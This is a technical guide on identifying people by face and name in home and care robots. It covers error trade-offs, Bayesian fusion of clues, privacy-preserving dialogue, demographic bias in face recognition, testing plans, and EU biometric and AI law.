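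## Combining face and name, and what to do when unsure

A robot with a face score and a name score has to turn them into one decision. The simplest way is to apply a threshold to each score and combine the results with a fixed rule. The robot can require both to identify the same person, or it can accept either one.

### Requiring both or accepting either

Suppose the face check misses a resident 5% of the time and the name check misses them 20% of the time. Suppose also that an unrelated visitor's face wrongly matches a particular resident 0.1% of the time, and the visitor's name 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, these illustrative rates give the following results:

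| Rule | Resident not recognised | Visitor mistaken for that resident |
|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Name alone | 20% | 1% |
| Require both | 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24% | 0.1% × 1% = 0.001% |
| Accept either | 5% × 20% = 1% | about 1.1% |

Over 950 encounters with residents, a robot that requires both the face and the name to match wrongly rejects residents 228 times, compared with about ten times if it accepts either match. But accepting either makes the robot about 1,100 times as likely to mistake a visitor for the resident.

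Kang and colleagues write that SUMMER checks both name and face, but they don't say what happens when the two disagree. Anyone building a similar system has to choose a rule for this, because the choice affects the error rates far more than a small change to either threshold.

### Why the errors are not independent

The same conditions often spoil both signals. At a dim, noisy party, the robot gets a poor picture and a poor recording. If both checks fail in a share *x* of encounters, the false-reject rate is *x* when the robot accepts either signal and 25% − *x* when it requires both. If the checks fail independently, *x* is 1%, but it could be as high as 5%, which would mean five times as many false rejects when the robot accepts either signal.

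Relatives cause a more serious problem because they often look alike and sometimes share names. Irfan and colleagues cite the case of a ten-year-old whose face unlocked the mother's iPhone X. Suppose a resident called Daniel has a nephew who is also called Daniel. The nephew's face matches his uncle's template 20% of the time, and his name passes the name check 80% of the time, as his uncle's does. A robot that requires both signals therefore mistakes the nephew for his uncle on about 16% of his visits (20% × 80%), compared with 0.001% for an unrelated visitor. One visit from the nephew adds about 330 times as many expected false accepts as 49 visits from unrelated people.

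### A name is a claim, not proof

A name still helps, because it tells the robot which template to check. Without one, the robot has to search everyone's templates. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, a stranger in a care home with 50 people enrolled has about a 5% chance of matching somebody. If the stranger first gives a name, the robot can make a 1:1 comparison, and the chance falls to 0.1%.

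Names aren't secret, because guests often hear them. An impersonator can give the name of the resident they most resemble. If the robot accepts either a face match or a name on its own, knowing a resident's name is enough to be identified as that resident.

The value of a matching name therefore depends on who else might be speaking. With the rates above, the name check for Daniel passes 80% of the time when he is speaking and 1% of the time when an unrelated visitor is, so a match multiplies the odds that the speaker is Daniel rather than the visitor by 80. If the alternative is his nephew, or someone pretending to be him, a match multiplies the odds by about 1 and adds almost no evidence.

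### Combining more clues in a Bayesian network

A fixed rule throws away information, because a face that barely passes counts as much as a near-perfect match. Irfan, Lyubova and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-modal Open-Set Person Identification in HRI*, kept the scores and combined them in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how probable each identity is from several uncertain clues. For each enrolled person *j*, and for "unknown", the probability is proportional to

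P(*j*) × P(face | *j*) × P(gender | *j*)^*a* × P(age | *j*)^*b* × P(height | *j*)^*c* × P(time | *j*)^*d*

Here P(*j*), the probability before the robot considers any clue, is the same for everyone. The weights *a* to *d* lie between 0 and 1, so an unreliable clue counts for less. The face always has a weight of 1. The "unknown" option gets a face score equal to the face threshold, so it ranks above any resident with a lower face score unless the other clues make up the difference.

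The network then compares the best and second-best probabilities:

*Q* = *n* × (P(best) − P(second best))

Here *n* is the number of people enrolled. If *Q* is too low, the robot treats the person as unknown.

As a simplified example, suppose face recognition gives Daniel a probability of 0.45, his son Sam 0.40 and "unknown" 0.15. *Q* is only 0.1, too low to name either of them with confidence. Suppose also that the estimated age is four times as likely for Daniel as for Sam or a stranger, and age has a weight of 0.5. This doubles Daniel's score (4^0.5 = 2). After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, and *Q* rises to about 0.7.

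The formula assumes that the clues are independent once the identity is known. Irfan and colleagues found this assumption acceptable in their 2021 follow-up, but they tested it on photos of celebrities, not families.

### What the extra clues gained

In the 2018 study, 14 people aged 24 to 40 met a Pepper robot over four weeks, which provided 66 images of each person. When everyone was enrolled, the network identified people correctly 4.4% more often than face recognition alone. In the open-set test, which included strangers, the gain was 1.4% at the same false alarm rate. Both gains are small, and they may be inflated because Irfan and colleagues chose the weights using data from the same 14 people. The software also found no face in 21% of the images, and the network can't identify anyone unless a face is detected.

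At most settings, the network also misidentified more strangers as enrolled people than face recognition did. When a stranger's face scores below the threshold, face recognition alone reports "unknown", but the network can still identify the stranger as a resident of about the same age and height.

The 2021 follow-up used photos of 200 celebrities, with simulated heights and visit times. On the larger of its two datasets, the network raised the share of enrolled people identified correctly from 26.8% to 65.7%, again with many more false alarms. The gain was large partly because the face software was so weak. With a current face model, it would be much smaller. The other clues alone identified 22.6% of people who came at regular times and only 1.3% of people who came at random times.

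Among the 14 participants, who were close in age, height was the most useful clue and age the least. The reverse was true of the celebrities, whose ages ranged from 10 to 63. In a family, age could help tell a parent from a child, but not one twin from the other.

These clues also introduce errors. In the 2018 study, the age estimates for one person typically varied by about nine years. In the follow-up, the software got gender wrong 10% of the time, and the network allows only "female" and "male". The clues also reduce privacy, because the robot stores each person's gender, age and height, and its record of visit times could show when someone is usually at home. For most homes, a better face model and a typed name reveal less than these estimates and are likely to help more.

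### What the robot should say

An unsure robot should ask a question that doesn't contain the answer. If it asks "Are you Daniel?", a stranger learns that a Daniel is enrolled and can easily say yes. Even honest people may not correct a wrong guess, as happened in Irfan and colleagues' coffee bar study. Testing a guess with a memory, such as "How did your hospital appointment go?", is worse because it reveals private information before the robot knows who is listening.

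The table assumes the robot has asked "Hello, who am I talking to?" and that Daniel is enrolled but Peter is not. A face "matches" if its best score passes the threshold and is clearly higher than the second-best, and is "uncertain" if the best score is just below the threshold or two residents score about the same. A name "matches" if it is identical to a stored name or alias, and is "uncertain" if it only looks or sounds similar to one, such as Daniela and Daniel.

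| Face | Name | What the robot says | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | "Hello, Daniel. Good to see you again." | Harmless preferences; private memories only after a PIN or phone check |
| Match | Uncertain | "Sorry, I didn't catch your name. Could you type it?" | Nothing until the typed name matches |
| Match | No match | "Hello, Peter. You can carry on as a guest, or open or create a profile on my screen." | Nothing from any profile |
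| Uncertain | Match | "Thanks, Daniel. Could you come closer and look at my camera?" | Nothing until a new picture matches |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | "Sorry, could you come closer and type your name?" | Nothing until both match |
| Uncertain | No match | "Hello, Peter. You can carry on as a guest, or open or create a profile on my screen." | Nothing from any profile |
| No match | Match | "Hello, Daniel. You can carry on as a guest, or open or create a profile on my screen." | Nothing from any profile, nor that another Daniel is enrolled |
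| No match | Uncertain | "Hello. You can carry on as a guest, or open or create a profile on my screen." | Nothing from any profile |
| No match | No match | "Hello, Peter. You can carry on as a guest, or open or create a profile on my screen." | Nothing from any profile |

If the face matches one resident and the name matches another, the robot should treat the person as a guest. The guest greeting is the same in every case so that a visitor can't use it to find out whether they look like a resident. Nobody has tested this table as a whole. Its main drawback is that a resident whom the robot fails to recognise has to open their profile by hand.

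The robot can safely repeat a name the person has just given, but not one taken from its own list of residents. That list can bias speech recognition towards the names on it, so the robot should repeat only names transcribed without it.

The robot should probably offer guest mode after two failed attempts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a 2025 study of construction-style tasks, found that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. The paper suggests that robots switch to verification or human confirmation after repeated errors.

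Some topics can be unsuitable even when the robot has identified the person correctly. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one caregiver objected to a robot discussing family or health in a hallway, where other people might hear.

### Load no profile until identity is settled

A language model can reveal anything it has been given, so a robot that uses one needs more than careful wording. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) simulated conversations between two people and an AI agent in a virtual room. Each person's profile contained four facts they had mentioned and four they had not. One person then asked the agent about the other.

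When the model Qwen3.6 had only the questioner's profile, 3.3% of its answers included an unmentioned fact about the other person, presumably by lucky guesses. With both profiles, this rose to 45.3%. For a second model, Mistral Small 3.2, the rate rose from 1.4% to 25.9%. The models leaked these facts even though they very rarely confused the two people.

Instructions only partly prevented disclosures. Qwen3.6 disclosed information on 47.5% of questions about unmentioned facts, and on 24.4% when told to use only what people had said aloud. A stricter instruction that called the profiles confidential cut the rate to 8.8%, but the model then also refused to answer many questions about facts the other person had already mentioned.

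Both were small open models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Still, it is much safer to keep a profile out of the model's input until the robot has identified the person, and to remove it when they leave. Pineda and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from RoboCafé, that a robot should identify the person before it applies anything from earlier encounters.

### How people react to mistakes

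People can be put off when a robot forgets them. Aschenbrenner and colleagues found that viewers rated Kim, the robot head, as less trustworthy when it didn't use what they had told it. At RoboCafé, 84% of first visits included some conversation, compared with 50% of return visits. The robot failed to recognise most returning customers, which may have discouraged them, but the novelty had also worn off and three regulars made more than half of the return visits.

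A wrong personal remark can be worse than none. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), a robot adapted its replies to people's emotions in some sessions. When it misread their emotions, some participants preferred the version that didn't adapt, although others were particularly pleased when it responded accurately. This supports using a neutral greeting when the robot is unsure who someone is.

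People may also forgive a robot's mistakes if it gets other things right. *Challenges of a Real-World HRI Study with Non-Native English Speakers* (2020), which describes the coffee-bar robot's trouble with foreign accents, concludes that personalisation can make up for a bad experience. But the study was small, and the robot's mistakes involved coffee rather than private conversations.

A robot can't rely on noticing its own mistakes. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people reacted visibly or audibly to 97.67% of a coffee robot's errors, but volunteered information in only 58.14% of cases. Their first reaction took 19 seconds on average, and a talkative robot could reveal a lot in that time. Those errors included dropped coffee capsules, which are easier to notice than a wrong name. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) found that software did worse than expected at detecting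 misunderstandings from people's faces. A visible "That's not me" button is a simple remedy, and the robot should also respond to the spoken phrase.

Admitting a mistake seems to help. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people working with a robot rated it more highly after a planning failure if it showed full awareness of the failure than if it showed none. In the construction-style study, the robot's expressive responses to its errors made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability, so an apology needs to come with a correction.

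### Correcting a wrong greeting

If someone says the robot has the wrong person, it should:

1. stop using the profile immediately
2. say "Sorry about that. What should I call you?" without explaining whom it had in mind
3. move everything it has stored since the greeting out of the wrong profile
4. remove any new pictures of the person from that profile's template
5. continue in guest mode until the person identifies themselves.

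The third step is much easier if the robot keeps each conversation separate until it ends, and adds it to a profile only if nobody has objected. If the robot revealed a resident's private information before the correction, it should also tell that resident.

### Merging and separating profiles

False rejects predictably lead to duplicate profiles. Before photographing someone it doesn't recognise, the Sanbot robot in *User modeling for social and affective robots* (2021) asks whether they want it to remember them next time. A regular visitor can then point out the mistake.

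The robot can compare templates and names to find likely duplicates, but it shouldn't merge them automatically. Daniel and his nephew have similar faces and the same name, so their separate profiles would look like duplicates. The robot should wait until Daniel has entered his PIN, then ask something like "Did you create another profile last Tuesday evening?" It should not show him what the other profile contains, since that profile may belong to his nephew. If the other profile has its own PIN, he should have to enter that too.

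Some merges will still be wrong, so the software should link the two profiles rather than combine their contents. Each memory keeps its original profile number, date and conversation, and each profile keeps its own face embeddings. The software can then undo a merge by removing the link. Conversations recorded after the merge were never assigned to either original profile, so the software should set them aside until someone says whose they are.

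If a language model has written one summary from two people's conversations, the software can't reliably separate what came from each person. It should delete the summary and write a new one for each person from the original conversations.

### Stronger proof for sensitive actions

A matching face and name are enough for a greeting or a favourite drink. The robot should require a PIN or confirmation on the person's own phone before it reads out private memories, merges profiles, replaces a template or changes a medication schedule. This verification should expire when the person leaves, or someone else could continue the conversation with full access.

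Stronger proof of identity doesn't prevent misuse by people with authorised access. *Who Should I Believe?* warns that such a person could maliciously change the information in a family health robot, for example in a case of domestic abuse. One resident's PIN should therefore never open another's profile, even if the first resident bought the robot. The robot should also notify people on their own phones when someone changes their profile or reminders, and let them reverse the change.

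## Checking whether errors fall unequally on different people

Most of the error rates given so far are averages across everyone tested. The same threshold can work well for one resident and badly for another, depending on their age, sex, skin tone and ancestry. A robot that often fails to recognise a grandmother, or that confuses two sisters, can still look accurate in a test of mostly young men.

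### Two errors with different causes

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its findings on this subject, attributes missed matches and false matches to different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on picture quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and it photographs very tall or short people at an angle unless someone adjusts it. False matches occur even in excellent pictures, because an algorithm can give pairs of different people higher similarity scores in one group than in another. This can happen when the training photos include too few faces from the higher-scoring group.

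A small shift in scores has a large effect. In the earlier bell-curve example, scores for pictures of different people averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the average for one group is 0.10 instead:

| Threshold | FMR, average score 0.05 | FMR, average score 0.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 9.3 |

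A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. The ratios from two studies of the same model can therefore be quite different just because the studies used different thresholds.

### InsightFace's scores by group

InsightFace publishes results by group for buffalo_s (the small model in SUMMER) and the larger buffalo_l. *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, which uses 1.6 million images of 242,143 people. The score is the share of same-person pairs that the model accepts at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000,000. Subtracting this score from 100% gives the false non-match rate (FNMR).

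| Group | buffalo_s: accepted / missed | buffalo_l: accepted / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 80.45% / 19.55% | 94.70% / 5.30% |
| South Asian | 73.39% / 26.61% | 93.16% / 6.84% |
| African | 69.45% / 30.55% | 90.29% / 9.71% |
| East Asian | 51.03% / 48.97% | 74.96% / 25.04% |

This doesn't mean that a robot with buffalo_s would miss half of its East Asian users. The FMR in this test is a hundred times stricter than the 0.01% suggested earlier for a home, and a looser threshold accepts more true matches.

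The scores also seem to mix the two errors. With a single threshold, the overall score would equal the average of the four group scores, weighted by the number of same-person pairs in each group. For buffalo_s that average is 70.4%, but InsightFace gives an overall score of 71.87%. The test therefore almost certainly used a separate threshold for each group, so that each had the same FMR. A robot with a single threshold would probably miss fewer East Asian people than the table suggests, but confuse them with each other more often.

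Switching to buffalo_l cuts missed matches by 73% for Caucasian faces and by 49% for East Asian faces. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrows from 29 percentage points to 20, but their ratio grows from 2.5 to 4.7. InsightFace's guide to choosing a model says its larger models typically stay within a few percentage points across groups, which seems inconsistent with the 20-point gap in its own table.

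East Asian faces also had the lowest scores with every baseline model that Deng and colleagues tested. Those models shared some of their training photos, so the cause could be the training photos, the test pictures or both.

### False matches on real faces

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) measured false matches directly, using one threshold for all groups. The study compared adults of the same sex and ethnic category in FairFace, a collection of photos labelled by race, sex and age. It tested seven open systems, including buffalo_l, at the threshold that gave an average false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

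The group with the highest false match rate had 2.8 to 3.6 times the rate of the group with the lowest, depending on the system. Women had 1.5 to 1.8 times the rate of men. When Geradts degraded the photos to the quality of security-camera stills, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups rose only slightly, to between 3.2 and 3.9. Better photos are therefore unlikely to remove the difference between groups.

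A commercial system used in forensic work had a wider gap on the original photos. Its FMR for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median and its FMR for white faces was 0.3 times the median, a ratio of 8.7. The order of the other groups is less certain. Black faces had a below-average FMR on one further collection of real photos and the highest of four groups on another. White faces had by far the lowest FMR on both.

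NIST's 2019 study found larger gaps, with demographic differences in most of the algorithms it tested. Geradts says FMR differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites an extreme case from NIST's 2022 follow-up, in which a threshold that gave an FMR of 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 gave about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. If four such women were enrolled, a visitor from the same group would have an 11% chance of being mistaken for at least one of them. With four of the Polish men enrolled and a visitor from their group, the chance would be 0.016%.

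The industry replies that the absolute rates are usually low. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a NIST example in which the FMR is 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that this is still only one in a thousand. That is a fair point about a single comparison, but in a home with four Black women enrolled, a visitor who is also a Black woman would have a 0.4% chance of a false match, the same as at the "looser" setting in the earlier example. For this household, a robot advertised at an FMR of 0.01% would actually work at 0.1%.

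Evidence from homes is missing, but face recognition errors have fallen unequally on different people in shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The regulators noted more false matches in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

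### Children

In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) photographed 30 children under three at visits spread over two years. They tested four face models at an FMR of 0.1%. The table shows the share of true matches accepted by MagFace, the best of the four.

| Age at enrolment | Up to 4 months later | 20 to 24 months later |
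|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| 1 to 1½ years | 43.3% | 29.5% |
| 2½ to 3 years | 64.7% | 51.1% |

When both pictures came from the same visit, all four models accepted more than 90% of the pairs, so a parent who tests the robot just after enrolling a toddler would get a misleadingly good result. Hossain and colleagues raised the last figure in the table from 51.1% to 63.6% by training the system to ignore changes between visits, but they tested this on only about six children, the fifth of the group held out from training.

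Schoolchildren are much easier to recognise. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, used classroom photos of children mostly aged 4 to 14. The equal error rate (EER) of an unmodified MagFace model rose from 1.18% six months after enrolment to 1.45% after one year and 2.49% after three years. Further training on real and computer-generated children's faces cut the six-month rate to 0.07% and the three-year rate to 0.98%.

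The photos were frontal, evenly lit and taken with a good camera, so a robot in a hallway will do worse. On a broader set of 14,344 children aged 2 to 16, the baseline models that Deng and colleagues tested accepted only 41% to 76% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The same models accepted 68% to 91% on the multi-ethnic test, even at a stricter rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

These results fit the earlier advice to replace children's templates regularly, though once a year may be enough for a cooperative ten-year-old. A robot shouldn't rely on a toddler's face at all, since within four months of enrolment even the best model failed to recognise about a third of children enrolled at two and a half or older.

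### Older people and people with facial differences

Older people are more often confused with each other. In Geradts's study, the commercial system's FMR for people aged 50 and over was 2.6 times the average on real photos. This matters most in a care home, where nearly everyone is in that age group. With 50 residents enrolled and an advertised FMR of 0.01%, about 0.5% of strangers would be expected to match a resident. If the FMR is 2.6 times as high for older visitors, about 1.3% of them would.

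None of these studies gives separate results for people with facial differences, such as scars, facial paralysis or a cleft lip. Recognition may work less well for them because an unusually placed or missing eye, nose or mouth could spoil the alignment before the network processes the face. The detector might also find no face, which would leave the person out of the accuracy figures.

Detector settings alone can hide many failures. At its default setting, the commercial system in Geradts's study found no face in 22% of the synthetic images. Changing the minimum face size reduced this to 3.3%. Anyone testing a robot should count undetected faces as missed matches and invite people with facial differences to take part.

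### Language models that compare faces

Some robots already use a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and a builder might want to use it to compare faces too. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person. The results leave out one model because it gave only two different scores.

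The best of the remaining eight models, FaceLLM-8B, was trained specifically on faces. Its EER was 5.13% on IJB-C, where each comparison often combines many pictures of a person, and 29.46% on RFW, which has fewer pictures per person and equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. On RFW, its EER was 21.23% for Asian faces and 35.25% for African faces. All eight models had their highest EER on African faces.

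On IJB-C, by contrast, Caucasian faces had the highest equal error rate (EER) with five of the eight models. So a builder can't assume that a language model has the same weaknesses as an ordinary face model, or that a result from one test will hold on another.

Similar error rates across groups can also mean that a model works badly for everyone. Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates on RFW, but its equal error rate (EER) was 49.18%, which is close to chance. Öztürk and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. For now, a robot should leave face comparison to a dedicated model, which is also much faster.

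### Why a low average says little about a family

An overall false match rate (FMR) usually includes many easy comparisons, such as those between people from different ethnic groups. In InsightFace's multi-ethnic test, these made up about 70% of the pairs of different people. If those pairs produced almost no false matches, an overall FMR of 0.01% would mean an average FMR of about 0.033% within groups (0.01% ÷ 0.30), and a higher rate in the worst group.

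The people in a family usually share their ancestry, and many are of the same sex or a similar age. Many of their visitors are relatives too. NIST comes closer to these conditions when it compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, but those people are unrelated. Twins and siblings are even harder to tell apart, as the earlier results on twins showed. A builder should therefore look for the false match rate (FMR) within the household's demographic groups and treat it as a best case.

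### A test plan

Two limits from the US government are useful targets, although neither applies to home robots. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) apply their FMR limit of 0.01% to every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. According to Marshalkin, the guidelines also require that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If the overall FMR is 0.008%, the worst group may reach 0.01%. The seven open systems in Geradts's study would probably fail the 25% limit, since their FMR for Southeast Asian faces was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of the median group.

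Checking a 25% difference takes a large test. If a test produces *k* errors, the 95% margin of error on the rate is roughly

±1.96/√*k*

A 25% margin requires *k* = (1.96/0.25)², or about 62 errors in each group. At an FMR of 0.01%, that takes 620,000 comparisons, or 1,115 people per group if each pair counts once. With InsightFace's minimum of 10/FMR comparisons, the margin would be 62%, which is too wide to check the limit. Measuring missed matches takes fewer people, since at an FNMR of 5%, 62 errors take about 1,240 attempts, or 248 people making five each.

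NIST's five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 combinations, which would take more than 55,000 people at 1,115 each. Few robot makers could recruit that many. They could measure false matches on existing labelled photo collections, degraded to look like the robot's pictures, and save their volunteers for the tests that need the robot's own camera. This plan is a suggestion that nobody has tried as a whole:

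| Test | Groups | Size |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, on labelled photos | Ancestry, sex and age, comparing people within the same group | 1,115 people per group for an FMR of 0.01% |
| Missed matches, on the robot | Light, medium and dark skin; women and men; schoolchildren, adults and over-65s; standing and seated users | 248 people per group, five approaches each, in daylight and lamplight |
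| Children over time | Ages 4 to 7, 8 to 12 and 13 to 17 | The same children at enrolment, 6 months and 12 months |
| Relatives | Siblings, and parents with their children | As many families as possible, with results kept separate |
| Facial differences | Volunteers with a range of conditions | Too varied for one error rate, so describe each failure |

One volunteer can count towards several groups, such as women, over-65s and people with dark skin. A small company that can recruit only 50 people per group would have a margin of about 55% on missed matches. A sample that size is enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to show that the robot meets the 25% limit.

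The manufacturer should publish:

- the model version, detector settings and threshold
- the FMR and FNMR for each group at that one threshold, with the number of people and the margin of error
- the share of pictures in which the detector found no face, by group
- the results for the worst group as prominently as the average.

The ratio between the highest and lowest FMR isn't enough on its own because, as Öztürk and colleagues point out, it becomes unstable when the lowest is close to zero. Margins of error should come from resampling people rather than individual comparisons, as in Geradts's study, because comparisons that share a person are not independent. With 50 groups, one or two may appear to exceed the limit by chance, so the manufacturer should retest those before drawing conclusions.

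### Weighing the remedies

Better lighting and enrolment are the easiest ways to reduce missed matches. The robot can set its exposure for the face instead of the whole room, tilt its camera for a child or someone in a wheelchair, and take enrolment pictures in the lighting where it will meet people. These steps do little to reduce false matches, which also occur with good pictures.

A larger model helps every group, and buffalo_l roughly halves missed matches even for the group it recognises least well. But a larger model may not make the system fairer. In Geradts's study, the model that was most accurate on still images had the largest differences between groups on video. A builder should choose the larger model for its accuracy and then measure the error rates for each group again.

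Per-group thresholds would equalise false match rates, but InsightFace's table suggests that the unfairness would then shift to missed matches. With the false match rate held equal, buffalo_s missed 49% of true matches for East Asian faces and 20% for Caucasian faces.

The robot would also have to classify everyone by ethnicity, including guests who never agreed to it. People of mixed ancestry may fit no category. When Geradts tried to assign people to groups automatically on one photo collection, the classifier was only 54% accurate. If the robot put a visitor in the wrong group, it would apply the wrong threshold. Geradts concludes that calibrating the system separately for each group is not practical, and NIST requires a fixed threshold because changing it for each group is "not feasible".

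Using one threshold strict enough for the group with the most false matches is simpler. In the bell-curve example, an FMR of 0.01% requires a threshold of 0.42 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. Using 0.47 for everybody raises the FNMR from about 7% to 14%, if same-person scores are alike in both groups. Residents would have to identify themselves another way twice as often, which seems acceptable for a robot that stores private conversations.

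Another option adjusts the scores without using group labels. The software compares each new face with a fixed set of other people's faces, and calculates the average *m* and standard deviation *d* of those scores. It then replaces the face's score *s* against a resident with

(*s* − *m*) / *d*

If a visitor scores 0.42 against a resident, and the visitor's scores against the fixed set average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the adjusted score is 3.7. If those scores average 0.10 instead, with the same standard deviation, the adjusted score is 3.2. A face that resembles many people therefore needs a higher raw score to match.

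On the degraded FairFace photos, this method used a set of 600 faces and cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.8. A version that used only the 100 highest scores narrowed the gap further, but when it was calibrated on synthetic pictures and tested on real surveillance pictures, it treated 4% to 7% of pairs of different people as evidence of a match. The basic version looks promising for a home robot, which could easily store 600 computer-generated faces, but it needs a new threshold and its own test.

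Whichever remedy the builder chooses, some residents will still have more trouble than others. The robot can count how often each person has to correct it or identify themselves by hand, and offer to take new enrolment pictures of anyone it often fails to recognise. If that doesn't help, the person should be able to tap their name or use a card or PIN instead, and still get all the same functions.

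## What the law requires before a home device recognises faces

Using a robot that recognises everyone equally well can still be illegal. Most of the rules depend on whether people agreed to have their faces analysed and on who controls the data. Few courts have considered robots in homes, so the best guidance comes from cases about doorbells, phones, theme parks and security cameras.

### What counts as biometric data in the EU

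The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data in Article 4(14) as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Face templates and voiceprints both meet this definition, so a robot that recognises people by voice alone needs the same legal basis as one that recognises faces. An ordinary photo doesn't meet it just because it shows a face, and face detection normally falls outside it because it doesn't identify anyone.

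Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with a short list of exceptions. The only realistic one for a consumer robot is explicit consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw at any time. A company's "legitimate interests", which can justify much ordinary data processing, are not an exception. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

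Open-set identification makes consent difficult because the robot has to compute a visitor's face embedding before it can classify the visitor as unknown. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, discusses a similar case in its guidelines on video devices. In that example, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives, and every VIP has consented. The Board considers this unlawful unless all the other guests whose faces the system checks have consented too.

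By the same reasoning, a robot in a hotel or care home can't scan everyone to find the people who agreed to be scanned. It can wait until an enrolled person taps their name, then check only that person's face.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for verification when the biometric data, or the means of using them, are under the person's sole control. This would suit a template stored on someone's own phone, but would be of little use for a shared robot that stores templates of the whole family.

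### The household exemption and its limits

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). So a grandmother who labels faces in a private photo album doesn't need her relatives' explicit consent under Article 9, and she probably doesn't need it to label their faces on a robot in her home either.

The EU's Court of Justice set a limit on this exemption in the *Ryneš* judgment of 2014. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put a camera under the eaves of his family's house after attacks on it. The camera recorded the entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Its footage helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. The court ruled that using a camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. It didn't ban such cameras, and it accepted that protecting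 a home could be a legitimate reason for using one.

*Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera and an earlier law with the same exemption, but its reasoning is relevant to mobile robots. A robot that stays in the living room is probably within the exemption, but if it waits by the front door and analyses people on the pavement, its owner may lose the exemption. A builder can reduce this risk by switching recognition off near doors and windows.

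The exemption also doesn't cover a care home, a hotel or a business run from someone's house. A paid carer in a private home is a harder case, because the home is also the carer's workplace. A household would be safer not to enrol carers' faces.

### Who is responsible when the cloud does the matching

The GDPR may still apply to the manufacturer when the owner is exempt, because under Recital 18 it covers companies that provide the means for household processing. The main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Two parties who decide this together are joint controllers, while a processor only handles data on a controller's behalf.

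The Familiar Faces feature on Amazon's Ring doorbells can tell an owner that "Chris" is at the door instead of "a person". In written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Ring (2025) confirmed that it matches faces in its cloud. When asked whether it would seek consent from anyone except camera owners, Ring referred to an in-app message reminding customers to follow laws that may require consent.

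A reminder is unlikely to be enough in the EU. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, the controller decides which data to use, how long to keep them and who may access them. Ring designs the matching system and sets the rules for deleting profiles, so it looks more like a controller, or a joint controller with the owner, than a processor. This is an interpretation of the guidance, not a court ruling on Ring.

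If templates never leave the robot and the manufacturer can't access them, the manufacturer has a good argument that it processes no biometric data itself. The argument could still fail, because the Court of Justice has held that a company can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A cloud backup, a remote diagnostic tool or a plan to improve the model with customers' pictures would weaken the argument considerably.

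### Verification, identification and emotions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system does. It distinguishes verification from remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A robot that asks someone to look at the camera after they give their name is close to verification. A robot that searches its stored face templates whenever somebody walks past is much closer to remote identification, even in a private home.

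| What the robot does | How the AI Act treats it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms one claimed identity | Not high-risk if this is its only purpose | No high-risk duties |
| Identifies people without their active involvement | High-risk | Originally 2 August 2026; proposed delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| Infers emotions from faces or voices in a home | High-risk | The same as above |
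| Infers emotions in a workplace or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Infers race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Banned | 2 February 2025 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A builder should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on the later date. High-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. They fall mainly on the provider, which for a home robot is usually the manufacturer. People who use an AI system privately don't have the duties of a professional operator.

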